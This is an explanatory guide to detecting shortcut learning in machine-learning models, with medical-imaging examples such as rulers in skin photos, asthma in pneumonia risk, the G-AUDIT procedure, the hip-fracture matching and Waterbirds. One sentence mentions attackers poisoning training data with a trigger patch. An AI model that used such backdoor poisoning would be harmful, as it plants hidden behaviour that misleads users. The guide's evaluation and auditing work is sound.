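# How to check whether a learned model relies on legitimate or spurious signals

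## What makes a signal legitimate or spurious

A learned model is a computer program fitted to examples so that it can predict an answer from the properties of an input. For instance, a developer might supply thousands of chest X-rays, each paired with the correct answer, or label, which here is the diagnosis. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A signal is any property of the input that carries information about the label, whether or not a person could see it. The optimisation procedure determines which signals the model uses, without anyone specifying them in advance.

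In older prediction tools such as clinical risk scores, doctors and statisticians choose the predictors (age, blood pressure, a few laboratory values) and use the data only to set how much each one counts. Anyone who doubts the score can check the list of predictors. Machine learning once resembled this more closely, because developers wrote code that turned raw data into the quantities they thought relevant. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe how automatic extraction replaced that work, so developers no longer stated explicitly which aspects of the data ought to matter. A diagnostic image model takes in raw pixels, which carry traces of the disease but also of the scanner, the hospital's practices and whatever else was in the frame. If one of these other traces predicts the label, the model may come to rely on it, and a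 good test score will not reveal that it has.

Evaluators have several ways of finding out which signals a model depends on. All of them require some idea of which signals it should depend on, which is harder to define than it looks.

### A horse and a ruler

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed audiences around Germany a horse called Clever Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and a zoo director, concluded in 1904 that no trick was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner, two conditions that had always gone together. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture and expression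 as the taps approached the right number, cues that von Osten didn't know he was giving.

The commission looked for fraud and correctly found none. Pfungst learned more because he separated two signals that normally occurred together. His critics were right that he never managed to make Hans answer wrongly by acting out the cues himself, which would have been stronger evidence than blocking the horse's view. Researchers who test learned models still argue over the difference between removing a signal and supplying a false one.

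Suppose a team trains a model on 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, half of which show cancer. Doctors at the clinic tend to place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so a ruler appears in 90% of the photographs with cancer and 10% of those without. A very crude model could predict cancer whenever a ruler is present and no cancer otherwise.

| Group | Photographs | Prediction of the ruler-only rule | Accuracy |
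|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, ruler | 450 | cancer | 100% |
| Cancer, no ruler | 50 | no cancer | 0% |
| No cancer, ruler | 50 | cancer | 0% |
| No cancer, no ruler | 450 | no cancer | 100% |

The rule classifies 900 out of 1,000 photographs correctly. Developers usually test a model on examples that they kept out of training but drew from the same source. New photographs from the same clinic have the same rulers in them, so the rule scores about 90% again. Many medical papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ruler rule's AUROC is 0.90, because only the cancer has a ruler in 81% of random pairs, and the two photographs tie in another 18%, which counts as half.

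Then the team installs the model in a clinic where nobody uses rulers. It predicts "no cancer" for every patient, so it misses every cancer, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. Its accuracy may still rise, because if one patient in twenty has cancer, a model that never predicts cancer is right 95% of the time.

External validation, which tests the model on data from another source such as a different hospital, would expose the rule unless the other hospital uses rulers in the same way. Worst-group accuracy would expose it without a second hospital. This is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining the label with a suspected signal (the four rows of the table), and here it is zero. But somebody has to suspect the ruler first and record which photographs contain one. Waiting for problems to appear in clinical use is a poor substitute for these tests. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019)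 point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that images in clinical use arrive without confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital may be unable to measure how far performance has dropped.

### A formal definition

The ruler rule is obviously flawed, but it is harder to explain in general what makes a signal spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) gives the common intuition that spurious features are useful in the training data but unreliable in general, and notes that researchers often use the term without defining it.

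Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, supply a definition. It starts from a set of features, which may be anything from single pixels to the colour of a bird's wing. A task maps some of them, the inputs *I*, to others, the targets *Y*, and the two sets do not overlap. A function c(f, y), with values from 0 to 1, measures how strongly an input feature f correlates with a target y in the data. Somebody must then name a subset *R* of the inputs, the features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The rest follows quickly:

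- A correlation c(f, y) is spurious if f lies outside *R*.
- A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model actually uses for its predictions.

A spurious correlation is a property of the data and the task, and a shortcut is a particular model's reliance on such a correlation. The 1,000 photographs contain the ruler correlation regardless of which model is trained on them, but a model that learned to use only the lesions would not have a shortcut.

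This definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label and to occur with more than one label, as the ruler occurs with both cancers and harmless moles. Steinmann and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of that survey, object that a spurious correlation can be perfect. The ruler example supports their objection. If the ruler had appeared in all 500 cancer photographs and no others, it would not count as spurious under the survey's definition, yet that dataset would be the most dangerous of all, because no photograph in it would contradict the rule that a ruler means cancer.

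Spurious correlations have two origins. World-induced correlations exist before anyone collects data. For example, waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so a model that should recognise the bird can do fairly well by recognising the lake. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the data is collected. If the only photographer who signs his pictures happens to supply the waterbirds, a signature will predict waterbirds in that dataset and nowhere else. The distinction matters because a larger and more representative sample should remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with the lake. The correlation between rulers and worrying lesions in skin photos could be either kind. It is world-induced if dermatologists everywhere measure the lesions that worry them, and sampling-induced if only the clinic that supplied the photos does.

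Some sampling-induced correlations are deliberate. An attacker may poison training data with a small coloured patch that triggers a chosen answer. Researchers also add spurious signals, called planted shortcuts, to the data so that they know what a check should find.

### Why "causal" is too simple a test

Statistics has a tidier rule, on which a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other. It would be convenient if evaluators could adopt it and keep only the causal signals. Medical diagnosis shows at once why they cannot:

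cancer → appearance of the lesion

The irregular border of a melanoma is an effect of the disease, so a model that detects melanoma from the border is predicting a cause from its effect. Castro and colleagues call such tasks anticausal. To test the direction, they ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not, so the disease affects the image. But if the label is a doctor's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" on looking at the lesion, editing the picture could change it, so the image affects the label. The same photographs can therefore pose a causal or an anticausal task, depending on where the labels came from. Brain scans are like the biopsy case. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) compares the pixel patterns of Alzheimer's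 disease to the tremor that a motion sensor records in a patient with Parkinson's. Both are symptoms, and a symptom doesn't have to cause a disease to be useful for diagnosing it.

Perhaps, then, anything downstream of the disease is a legitimate signal. The ruler rules that out as well:

cancer → appearance of the lesion → doctor's suspicion → ruler

Like an irregular border, a ruler in a photo of a skin lesion can be an effect of cancer, but a less direct one. It is there because a doctor found the lesion suspicious and measured it, a habit that differs from clinic to clinic. Whether the ruler is a legitimate signal also depends on what the model is for. A clinic that wants an independent assessment of the lesion gains little from a model that relies on the doctor's suspicion.

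Correlations can also arise with no causal path between signal and label in either direction. A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. In the bird example, on one way of drawing it, the bird's bodily characteristics are the confounder:

habitat ← characteristics of the bird → waterbird or landbird

Many machine-learning papers loosely call the misleading signal itself a "confounder", which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. A confounded correlation can still be useful. Bell and Wang use the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation between them is spurious by the statistical rule. But it is also stable, and someone might predict the tides fairly well from the night sky.

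Conversely, a causal signal can still be untrustworthy. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) consider the word "not" in a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The word affects a sentence's sentiment but isn't enough to make a review negative, since "not bad" is mild praise. They grade features by necessity (whether removing the word would change the label) and sufficiency (whether adding it would produce the label), both in a given context, and count features with low sufficiency as spurious. They concede that a strict reading would make nearly every word spurious, because context can modify almost any word's effect, so in practice they use a threshold.

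### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case of a real correlation that misleads. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each predictor one visible weight. The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

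Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Yet the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population of pneumonia patients. The explanation is the doctors' judgement and not the result of an experiment. Caruana's later account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, has them saying that the pattern was "probably" true, and adds that people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. As a diagram:

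asthma → more dangerous pneumonia → higher risk of death

asthma → earlier and more intensive care → lower risk of death

The records show the combined effect of asthma's danger and the care that patients with asthma receive, and the care outweighs the danger. A model used to decide admissions would send these patients home because the records show that they survive, and so would remove the hospital care that kept them alive.

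A held-out test does not reveal the problem, because its patients received the same care. Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again two decades later in a dataset of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, using a newer method that draws a separate, readable curve for each predictor. That model had the best AUROC of those they compared, 0.857. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected, but had not confirmed, that earlier and more aggressive care explained these results too.

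The formal definition handles this case poorly. People chose all 46 predictors in that dataset, as they would for a risk score, and any doctor would call asthma relevant, so sorting features into relevant and irrelevant would not flag it. The problem is that the relation between asthma and death holds under one policy of care and would reverse under another. A legitimate signal therefore has to meet two conditions, of which asthma meets only the first: it must belong to the intended way of solving the task, and it must keep its relation to the label where the model will be used.

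The project went ahead with logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it. They could also have repaired the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the patients with asthma, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women might also receive especially aggressive care, and if the network had learned that pregnancy lowered the risk, using its predictions would keep them out of hospital.

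### The same signal under a different task

If the hospital had wanted to forecast how many of its pneumonia patients would die under its existing routine, treating asthma as a sign of lower risk would have been correct and useful. The change of purpose would make the signal legitimate, even though the data and the correlation stayed the same. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with their bird images. If the task is to sort the birds by where they live, the background becomes relevant and the plumage becomes spurious. Similarly, a program that searched an archive for lesions that had worried a doctor could legitimately use the ruler.

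Researchers mostly judge spuriousness in this practical way, whatever the statistics textbooks say. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers for the reasons they gave against a correlation. Only 12 of them, 4%, relied on causality. The commonest complaint, in 44%, was that a correlation would not generalise to new data; 36% complained that it was irrelevant to the task, 28% that it was harmful, and 18% that a human would not use it. (A paper could count more than once.)

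A legitimate signal must be relevant to the task and must generalise. It should not also have to match human judgement, because a model might find a true sign of disease that no doctor has noticed, and finding such signs is one reason to build a model. Harm is a separate matter, since some fields forbid the use of a signal such as a person's sex, however well it generalises.

Bell and Wang observe that papers rarely specify the data to which a correlation should generalise, and that no correlation holds in all conceivable data. "Works in new clinics" is therefore too vague to test. An evaluator needs to know which clinics, with which patients and cameras, and how staff will use the prediction.

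### Why training favours shortcuts

The photographs of skin cancer contain lesions as well as rulers, so a model could in principle learn from the lesions alone. Nothing in ordinary training pushes it to. The procedure minimises the average error over the training examples, and in the ruler data that average is

0.45 × (error on cancers with a ruler) + 0.05 × (error on cancers without) + 0.05 × (error on harmless lesions with a ruler) + 0.45 × (error on harmless lesions without)

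The ruler-only rule fails completely on both small groups, but its penalty is only 0.10. Many other rules would fit about as well, which is called underspecification, and we cannot tell from the labels which one the developers intended.

Noise in the legitimate signal can make a model favor the spurious one. Suppose the lesions are hard to read, so that their appearance alone gives the right answer 85% of the time, for cancers and harmless lesions alike. The ruler, at 90%, is now the better predictor. If the two signals are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, the best possible combination follows the ruler when they disagree. For a lesion that looks cancerous and has no ruler beside it, the appearance multiplies the odds of cancer by 85/15, about 5.7, and the missing ruler divides them by 9. The probability of cancer is then about 39%, so the model predicts "no cancer". By the standard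 used in training, this is the best prediction. Steinmann and colleagues list this among the main reasons for shortcuts, which models tend to learn when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

A network can rely on the ruler even where it is the weaker predictor, because the ruler is easier to learn. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which researchers call simplicity bias, and a straight edge with regular marks is simpler than the texture of a melanoma. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which networks ignored a more informative feature altogether in favour of a simpler one. They also describe how the spurious signal tends to dominate predictions early in training, which delays the learning of the intended features, and how traces of it remain in the model even after it has learned those features.

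Making a model larger does not by itself solve this problem. A model with far more adjustable numbers than it needs can keep the ruler rule for 900 photographs and memorise the 100 exceptions, which brings its training error to zero without it learning much about skin. Simplicity is also only part of the explanation. Steinmann and colleagues note that, depending on the data and the task, models sometimes rely on the spurious signal even when it is no easier to learn than the relevant one.

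### Four questions for a check

A claim that a model "relies on the ruler" bundles together several claims that call for different evidence. It helps to take them apart.

An evaluator can check whether the signal is available in the data without examining the model, either by comparing how often rulers appear in images of cancers and of harmless lesions or by testing how well the ruler alone predicts the label. A strong correlation means that a model could have learned the shortcut during training, but it doesn't show that the model did.

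To test whether a model encodes a signal, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property of the input from the model's representation. The representation is the long lists of numbers the model computes between input and output. If a probe can identify from these numbers alone which photographs contain a ruler, the model encodes that information. But the information may have no influence on the model's answer.

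Testing whether a model uses a signal takes an intervention, or something close to one. Evaluators can make a counterfactual input and see whether the prediction changes. For example, they can erase a ruler from a copy of a photograph while trying to leave everything else unchanged. They can also intervene on the model's representation. Steinmann and colleagues describe ShorT, a method that alters a medical model's encoding of an attribute such as age and measures the effect on performance and fairness. Attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction according to some method, also provide evidence of use, but that evidence depends heavily on the method.

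Whether relying on a signal does harm depends on where the model is used. The ruler-only model, which predicts cancer whenever a photograph includes a ruler, is harmless in the clinic that produced its photographs as long as the doctors there keep measuring what worries them, though it adds nothing to what they already suspect. In a clinic without rulers, the same model misses every cancer. An evaluator therefore can't judge harm by inspecting the model alone.

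## Auditing the data for shortcuts a model could take

Before anyone trains a model, an evaluator can search the data for signals the model could use as shortcuts. A shortcut has to predict the label and leave some trace in the input. If a clinic books its most worrying patients on Tuesdays, the weekday predicts cancer, but a model that sees only the photographs can use the weekday only if something in the photographs also changes on Tuesdays.

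Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, introduced G-AUDIT, a procedure based on these two requirements, which they call utility and detectability. It takes the inputs, their labels and any recorded attributes, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the image dimensions, and scores each attribute separately. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for medical images, tested the idea with hundreds of trained models. The screening reliably identified nearly imperceptible artifacts that biased models.

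### Utility

The utility of an attribute A is the mutual information between it and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, which measures how uncertain the label is before we know the attribute A. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know A. Entropy in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible label, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

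Half of the 1,000 photographs in the ruler example show cancer, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Among photographs with a ruler 90% show cancer, and among those without one 90% do not. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The ruler therefore supplies about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to know the label, even though it matches the label 90% of the time, because mutual information falls quickly as errors appear. An attribute that matched the label 75% of the time would carry 0.19 bits, and one that matched it 63% of the time only about 0.05.

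The unadjusted formula gives inflated scores to attributes with many possible values. For example, a file number unique to each photograph scores high because it determines every label in the dataset, even though it can't help predict the label of a new patient. G-AUDIT adjusts the score for the number of categories to account for this.

### Detectability

To measure detectability, the evaluator trains a second model, the surrogate, to predict the attribute from the input:

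1. Divide the dataset into several equal parts.
2. Set one part aside and train the surrogate on the rest.
3. Use it to predict the attribute for the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a surrogate that never trained on it.
5. Compute the mutual information between the true attribute and the predicted one.

A ruler is easy to see. If the surrogate were right for 98% of photographs with rulers and 98% of those without, detectability would be about 0.86 bits out of a possible 1.

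There is a complication. Suppose the clinic's office adds a billing code to the files of 90% of cancer patients and, by mistake, to 10% of the others. The code has the same utility as the ruler but leaves no trace in any photograph. A surrogate could still guess it fairly well, by recognising the cancer and inferring that the patient probably has the code. Where the disease affects the image, G-AUDIT guards against this by training one surrogate on the cancers and another on the harmless lesions. Within either group, telling cancer from non-cancer no longer helps. The evaluator should also score the two groups separately. Drenkow and colleagues describe pooling the predictions, and then a surrogate that guessed "code" for every cancer and "no code" for every harmless lesion would score 0.53 bits without detecting anything. (In their skin images the attributes have such low utility that this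 could add very little.)

Splitting the data by label can create a misleading association between the input and the attribute when the label depends on both. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of patients who died, some from injuries and some from disease. Among the dead, a patient without wounds is more likely to have been ill, so injury and disease predict each other even if they are unrelated among patients in general. For tasks like this, the procedure trains a single surrogate on all the data.

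The evaluator then plots each attribute's detectability against its utility. The ruler scores high on both, which makes it a potential shortcut, while the billing code does not. The irregular border of a melanoma would also score high on both if anyone had recorded it, because it predicts cancer and is visible in the photograph. The scores can't distinguish a symptom from a shortcut, so someone who knows the field has to review the high-ranking attributes and decide which belong to the task.

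### Results in images, notes and tables

Drenkow and colleagues first audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions. They reduced the diagnoses to malignant or benign and left out images with missing attributes. Their scores are adjusted for chance, so they aren't exactly bits.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
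| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The surrogates could recover an image's original height and width even though they received every image at the same size, 224 by 224 pixels. Something else in the pictures must vary with the original dimensions, and the researchers suggest that these stand in for the type of camera or the clinic. Skin colour is fairly detectable but has no utility here, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut to malignancy. (It might still do worse on darker skin for other reasons, such as a shortage of examples.)

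To measure how much a utility as low as 0.05 could affect performance, the researchers planted a shortcut, a mark that was always detectable. They first made the mark match the label in every image, then flipped it in a random share of images to lower its utility. Flipping it in 10% of a balanced dataset would match the ruler's utility. They trained a diagnostic model at each level and tested it twice, once with the mark's usual relation to the label and once with that relation fully reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the year and the image dimensions, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower in the reversed test. This is an approximate upper bound on the damage, because real attributes are harder to detect than the planted mark and a new clinic would rarely reverse a correlation so thoroughly.

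The second dataset contained 5,201 passages from clinical notes at Johns Hopkins, and the tasks were to recognise different kinds of stigmatising language about patients. Each passage consisted of a word such as "claims" or "refused" with ten words on either side. The recorded attributes were the patient's race and sex and the clinical specialty. On two of the three tasks, which concerned patients' compliance and their appearance or demeanour, specialty had higher utility than race or sex, so a check limited to protected characteristics would have missed the strongest candidate for a shortcut. In this dataset, everyone in obstetrics and gynaecology was female, and about 95% of the children in paediatrics were Black. A model that relied only on specialty could therefore still treat patients differently by race or sex.

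The third task was to predict deaths in intensive care from a table of 34,386 patient records. The most detectable attributes included missing values, especially a missing temperature, and the use of a ventilator or of drugs such as dopamine. High detectability means little in a table because the model receives many of these attributes directly as columns, so the evaluator has to rely more on utility and on judgement. The judgement is hard because ventilator use reflects how ill a patient is but also a decision by the staff, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma, and another hospital may decide differently. The calibration with a planted attribute gave worst-case AUROC drops of up to 0.2 for some attributes.

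### Predicting from the wrong part of the input

A partial-input baseline tests many signals at once. The evaluator trains a model on the metadata alone, or on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to solve the task. With the skin photographs, the evaluator could remove the lesion and train on the rest of each image. If the model still predicts cancer well, the surroundings contain signals that predict the label, even if nobody has identified them yet. *Mask of Truth* applies a version of this test to medical images by masking different regions, and language researchers do it by training on only half of each text.

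For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Of these X-rays, 3% showed a fracture. They also had five facts about each patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen) and 14 about the hospital's routine, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. To predict fractures, they used only information the hospital had when it took the image.

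A model using only the bone image reached an AUROC of 0.78, one using only the patient data reached 0.79, and one using only the hospital data reached 0.89. Adding the image to the hospital data did not improve the result, although combining all three sources raised the AUROC to 0.91.

The hospital's routine therefore had high utility. It was also detectable, because models given only the X-ray could predict all 19 patient and hospital variables better than chance. They identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98 and priority orders with 0.79.

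Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets to find out whether the fracture model used any of this. They matched each X-ray with a fracture to the most similar X-ray without one, first by age and sex, then by all the patient variables, and then by the hospital variables as well.

| Test set | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection of non-fractures | 0.77 |
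| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance. Many studies match by little more than age and sex, which would have revealed almost nothing here.

The result is stronger evidence about this model than about hip X-rays. The researchers had only 572 training images with fractures and extracted the fracture labels automatically from radiologists' reports. They shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and passed only ten summary numbers from that network to the final classifier. This processing might erase a fine fracture line but would preserve the overall look of a scanner's images.

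They then repeated the matching on an Australian model by William Gale and colleagues, which first located the hip joint and then examined it at much higher resolution. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. This was an easier test, because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on and weaker links between hospital routine and fracture. Still, the model had evidently learned to find fractures without much help from the recorded variables.

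A recent fall makes a fracture more likely, but a model's reliance on such patient data can still cause problems. A radiologist who already knows about the fall and adds it to the model's score may count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but the radiologist could not tell which patients it affected.

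### Negative controls

In a negative control, the evaluator keeps the inputs but replaces the label with one the inputs shouldn't reveal. Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether a person ate refried beans or drank beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUROCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the networks are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

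The networks must have used something that correlates with diet. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' institution, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and adds that a network could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. But beer drinking is not a perfect negative control. If the men in the study drank more beer than the women, a network that could recognise a man's knee could predict beer drinking better than chance without using equipment differences. The experiment shows that a network can predict a label from indirect signals in an image, but not whether those signals are anatomical or technical.

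It also gives other researchers a baseline. Someone who trains a network on the same X-rays and reports an AUROC of 0.73 for a disease hasn't yet shown that the disease is visible in the knee, because a network can predict beer drinking from those X-rays with the same AUROC.

Hill and his colleagues tried to remove the misleading signals and had only marginal success, because the networks found other patterns to use instead.

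### Two scanners of the same model

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found that images from four scanners of the same commercial model were not interchangeable. One scanner had broken sensors that left streaks and a noise pattern of faint rings, and in another every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

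The researchers corrected these faults until the visible differences had mostly gone, but a network could still distinguish the two scanners used on patients with an AUROC of 1.0. When given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

They then varied the scanner's utility while its detectability stayed high. From images of 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs), they assembled training sets in which the scanner and the diagnosis correlated to different degrees. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no correlation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. A model trained on data with a coefficient of 0 performed about equally well on images from both scanners. One trained at −0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger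 correlation, but did steadily worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. At the extremes, the models' predictions depended on the scanner alone.

This experiment shows why an audit needs both scores. The scanner was just as recognisable in the uncorrelated data, and the network's early layers still encoded it, but identifying the scanner did not help the model predict the diagnosis.

The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25. In a balanced dataset, that means the scanner matches the diagnosis 62.5% of the time and carries about 0.05 bits of information about it. This is close to the utility of the year and image dimensions in the skin collection, so a score that low can matter. How much it matters depends on the difficulty of the task. Here the disease was hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77, while the scanner was very easy to identify. Bender and colleagues expect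 that a model with an easier diagnosis might tolerate a stronger correlation. They also note that their two clinical scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so identical machines might differ less.

### Signals that escape an audit

An attribute that has no utility by itself can become useful in combination with another. Suppose doctors at one clinic put rulers beside worrying lesions, while doctors at a second use them only for harmless moles that they want to monitor. The two habits could cancel out in the pooled photographs, so that the ruler's measured utility is zero bits. A model that recognised each clinic from its camera could still use the ruler to predict the diagnosis at both. G-AUDIT assumes that such exact cancellation doesn't occur, but weaker versions do. In the hip data, 15 of the 19 patient and hospital variables were associated with fracture overall,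 and the other four showed an association only when Badgeley and colleagues looked at each scanner separately.

Low detectability is also weaker evidence than high detectability, because a better surrogate might detect what the first one missed. Drenkow and colleagues tried six kinds of surrogate on the intensive-care data and found that the scores varied, and that stronger models did not always give higher scores. They suggest using several surrogates.

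The largest gap is that the records can omit a shortcut. None of the seven attributes in the skin audit indicates whether a photograph contains a ruler, so the procedure could have detected this shortcut only indirectly, through the year or the image dimensions, if rulers were common at particular clinics. A baseline trained on the skin around the lesion might show that something there predicts cancer, but someone would still have to look at the photographs to learn that it was the ruler.

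## Testing performance where the shortcut stops helping

Once someone has recorded which photographs contain a ruler, an evaluator can test whether a trained model relies on the rulers by scoring it on cases where the ruler no longer indicates the right answer. The model should score about the same on these cases as on others if it judges the lesion, and much worse if it relies on the ruler.

### Scoring each group

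The simplest method is a group test, which measures accuracy separately for each combination of label and signal and reports the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. The ruler-only rule scores 90% overall but 0% on both the 50 cancers without a ruler and the 50 harmless lesions with one.

Fifty cases are enough to expose a complete failure. If a model gets none of 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs only from 0 to about 7%. Milder reliance on the ruler is harder to measure. If a model gets 40 of the 50 right, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, whereas the same 80% score in a group of 450 gives 76% to 83%. The evaluator would need about 250 cancers without a ruler to narrow the estimate to five points either way. Only one cancer in ten lacks a ruler, so the clinic would have to photograph about 2,500.

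Picking the lowest score also biases the result downwards. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups and the evaluator tests 50 photographs from each. By chance alone, the lowest of the four scores will average about 74%. It is worth testing the worst group again on new photographs before attributing a gap of that size to a shortcut.

Even a real gap in performance can have a cause other than the shortcut. Doctors put rulers beside lesions that worry them, so the cancers without a ruler are mostly ones that looked harmless. A model that ignored rulers would probably miss more of these too.

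### Waterbirds

Researchers can avoid that problem by building the images themselves. To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). A model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Since the researchers chose the backgrounds, a waterbird on land should be about as easy to recognise as one on water.

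ResNet50, a standard image network, was trained until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 of those waterbirds. Its average accuracy on the test images was 97.3%, with the groups weighted to match the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It had largely memorised the exceptions in the training data. The same happened with photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and pairs of sentences (MultiNLI), where the correlations already existed in the data.

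| Dataset | Label | Suspected signal | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | sex | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Average accuracy barely reflects how badly a model does on its worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the Waterbirds images, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

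They also tried group DRO, a training method that minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average error. With one pass through the data, it raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0% and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.2%. Ordinary training had therefore done badly on the worst group because it made too little use of the bird, not because the images were too difficult to classify.

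Waterbirds was still in use in 2026. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same four groups and worst-group score. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 75.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. This version wasn't trained on Waterbirds, so the 95% split can't explain the gap. The model may have learned to associate birds with habitats from its own training data, where the correlation is probably real.

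*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) calls Waterbirds and the hair-colour task contrived because their correlations come from unrepresentative training data, and it offers a benchmark of correlations that arise outside such tasks. The criticism is fair if the aim is to discover unknown shortcuts, because Waterbirds tests whether a model relies on one signal that researchers already know about.

### Stratifying, matching and reweighting

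Most evaluators can't paste lesions onto new skin, but they can run a stratified test, in which they split their existing test data by the suspected signal and score each part separately. If they put photographs with rulers in one part and those without in the other, the ruler can't help to rank photographs within either part, so the ruler-only rule has an AUROC of 0.5 in both. Researchers also test cancer models this way, stratifying by biological traits that tend to occur together.

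AUROC within each part can still miss a model's partial reliance on the shortcut. Suppose a model gives each lesion a score from 0 to 10 for its appearance and adds 3 points if it detects a ruler. Among photographs with rulers, every lesion gets the extra 3 points, so the ranking depends only on the lesions' appearance and the AUROC may be excellent. But the clinic applies one cut-off to all photographs, and a cancer without a ruler is more likely to fall below it. Evaluators should therefore also report the error rates in each group at the cut-off that doctors will use.

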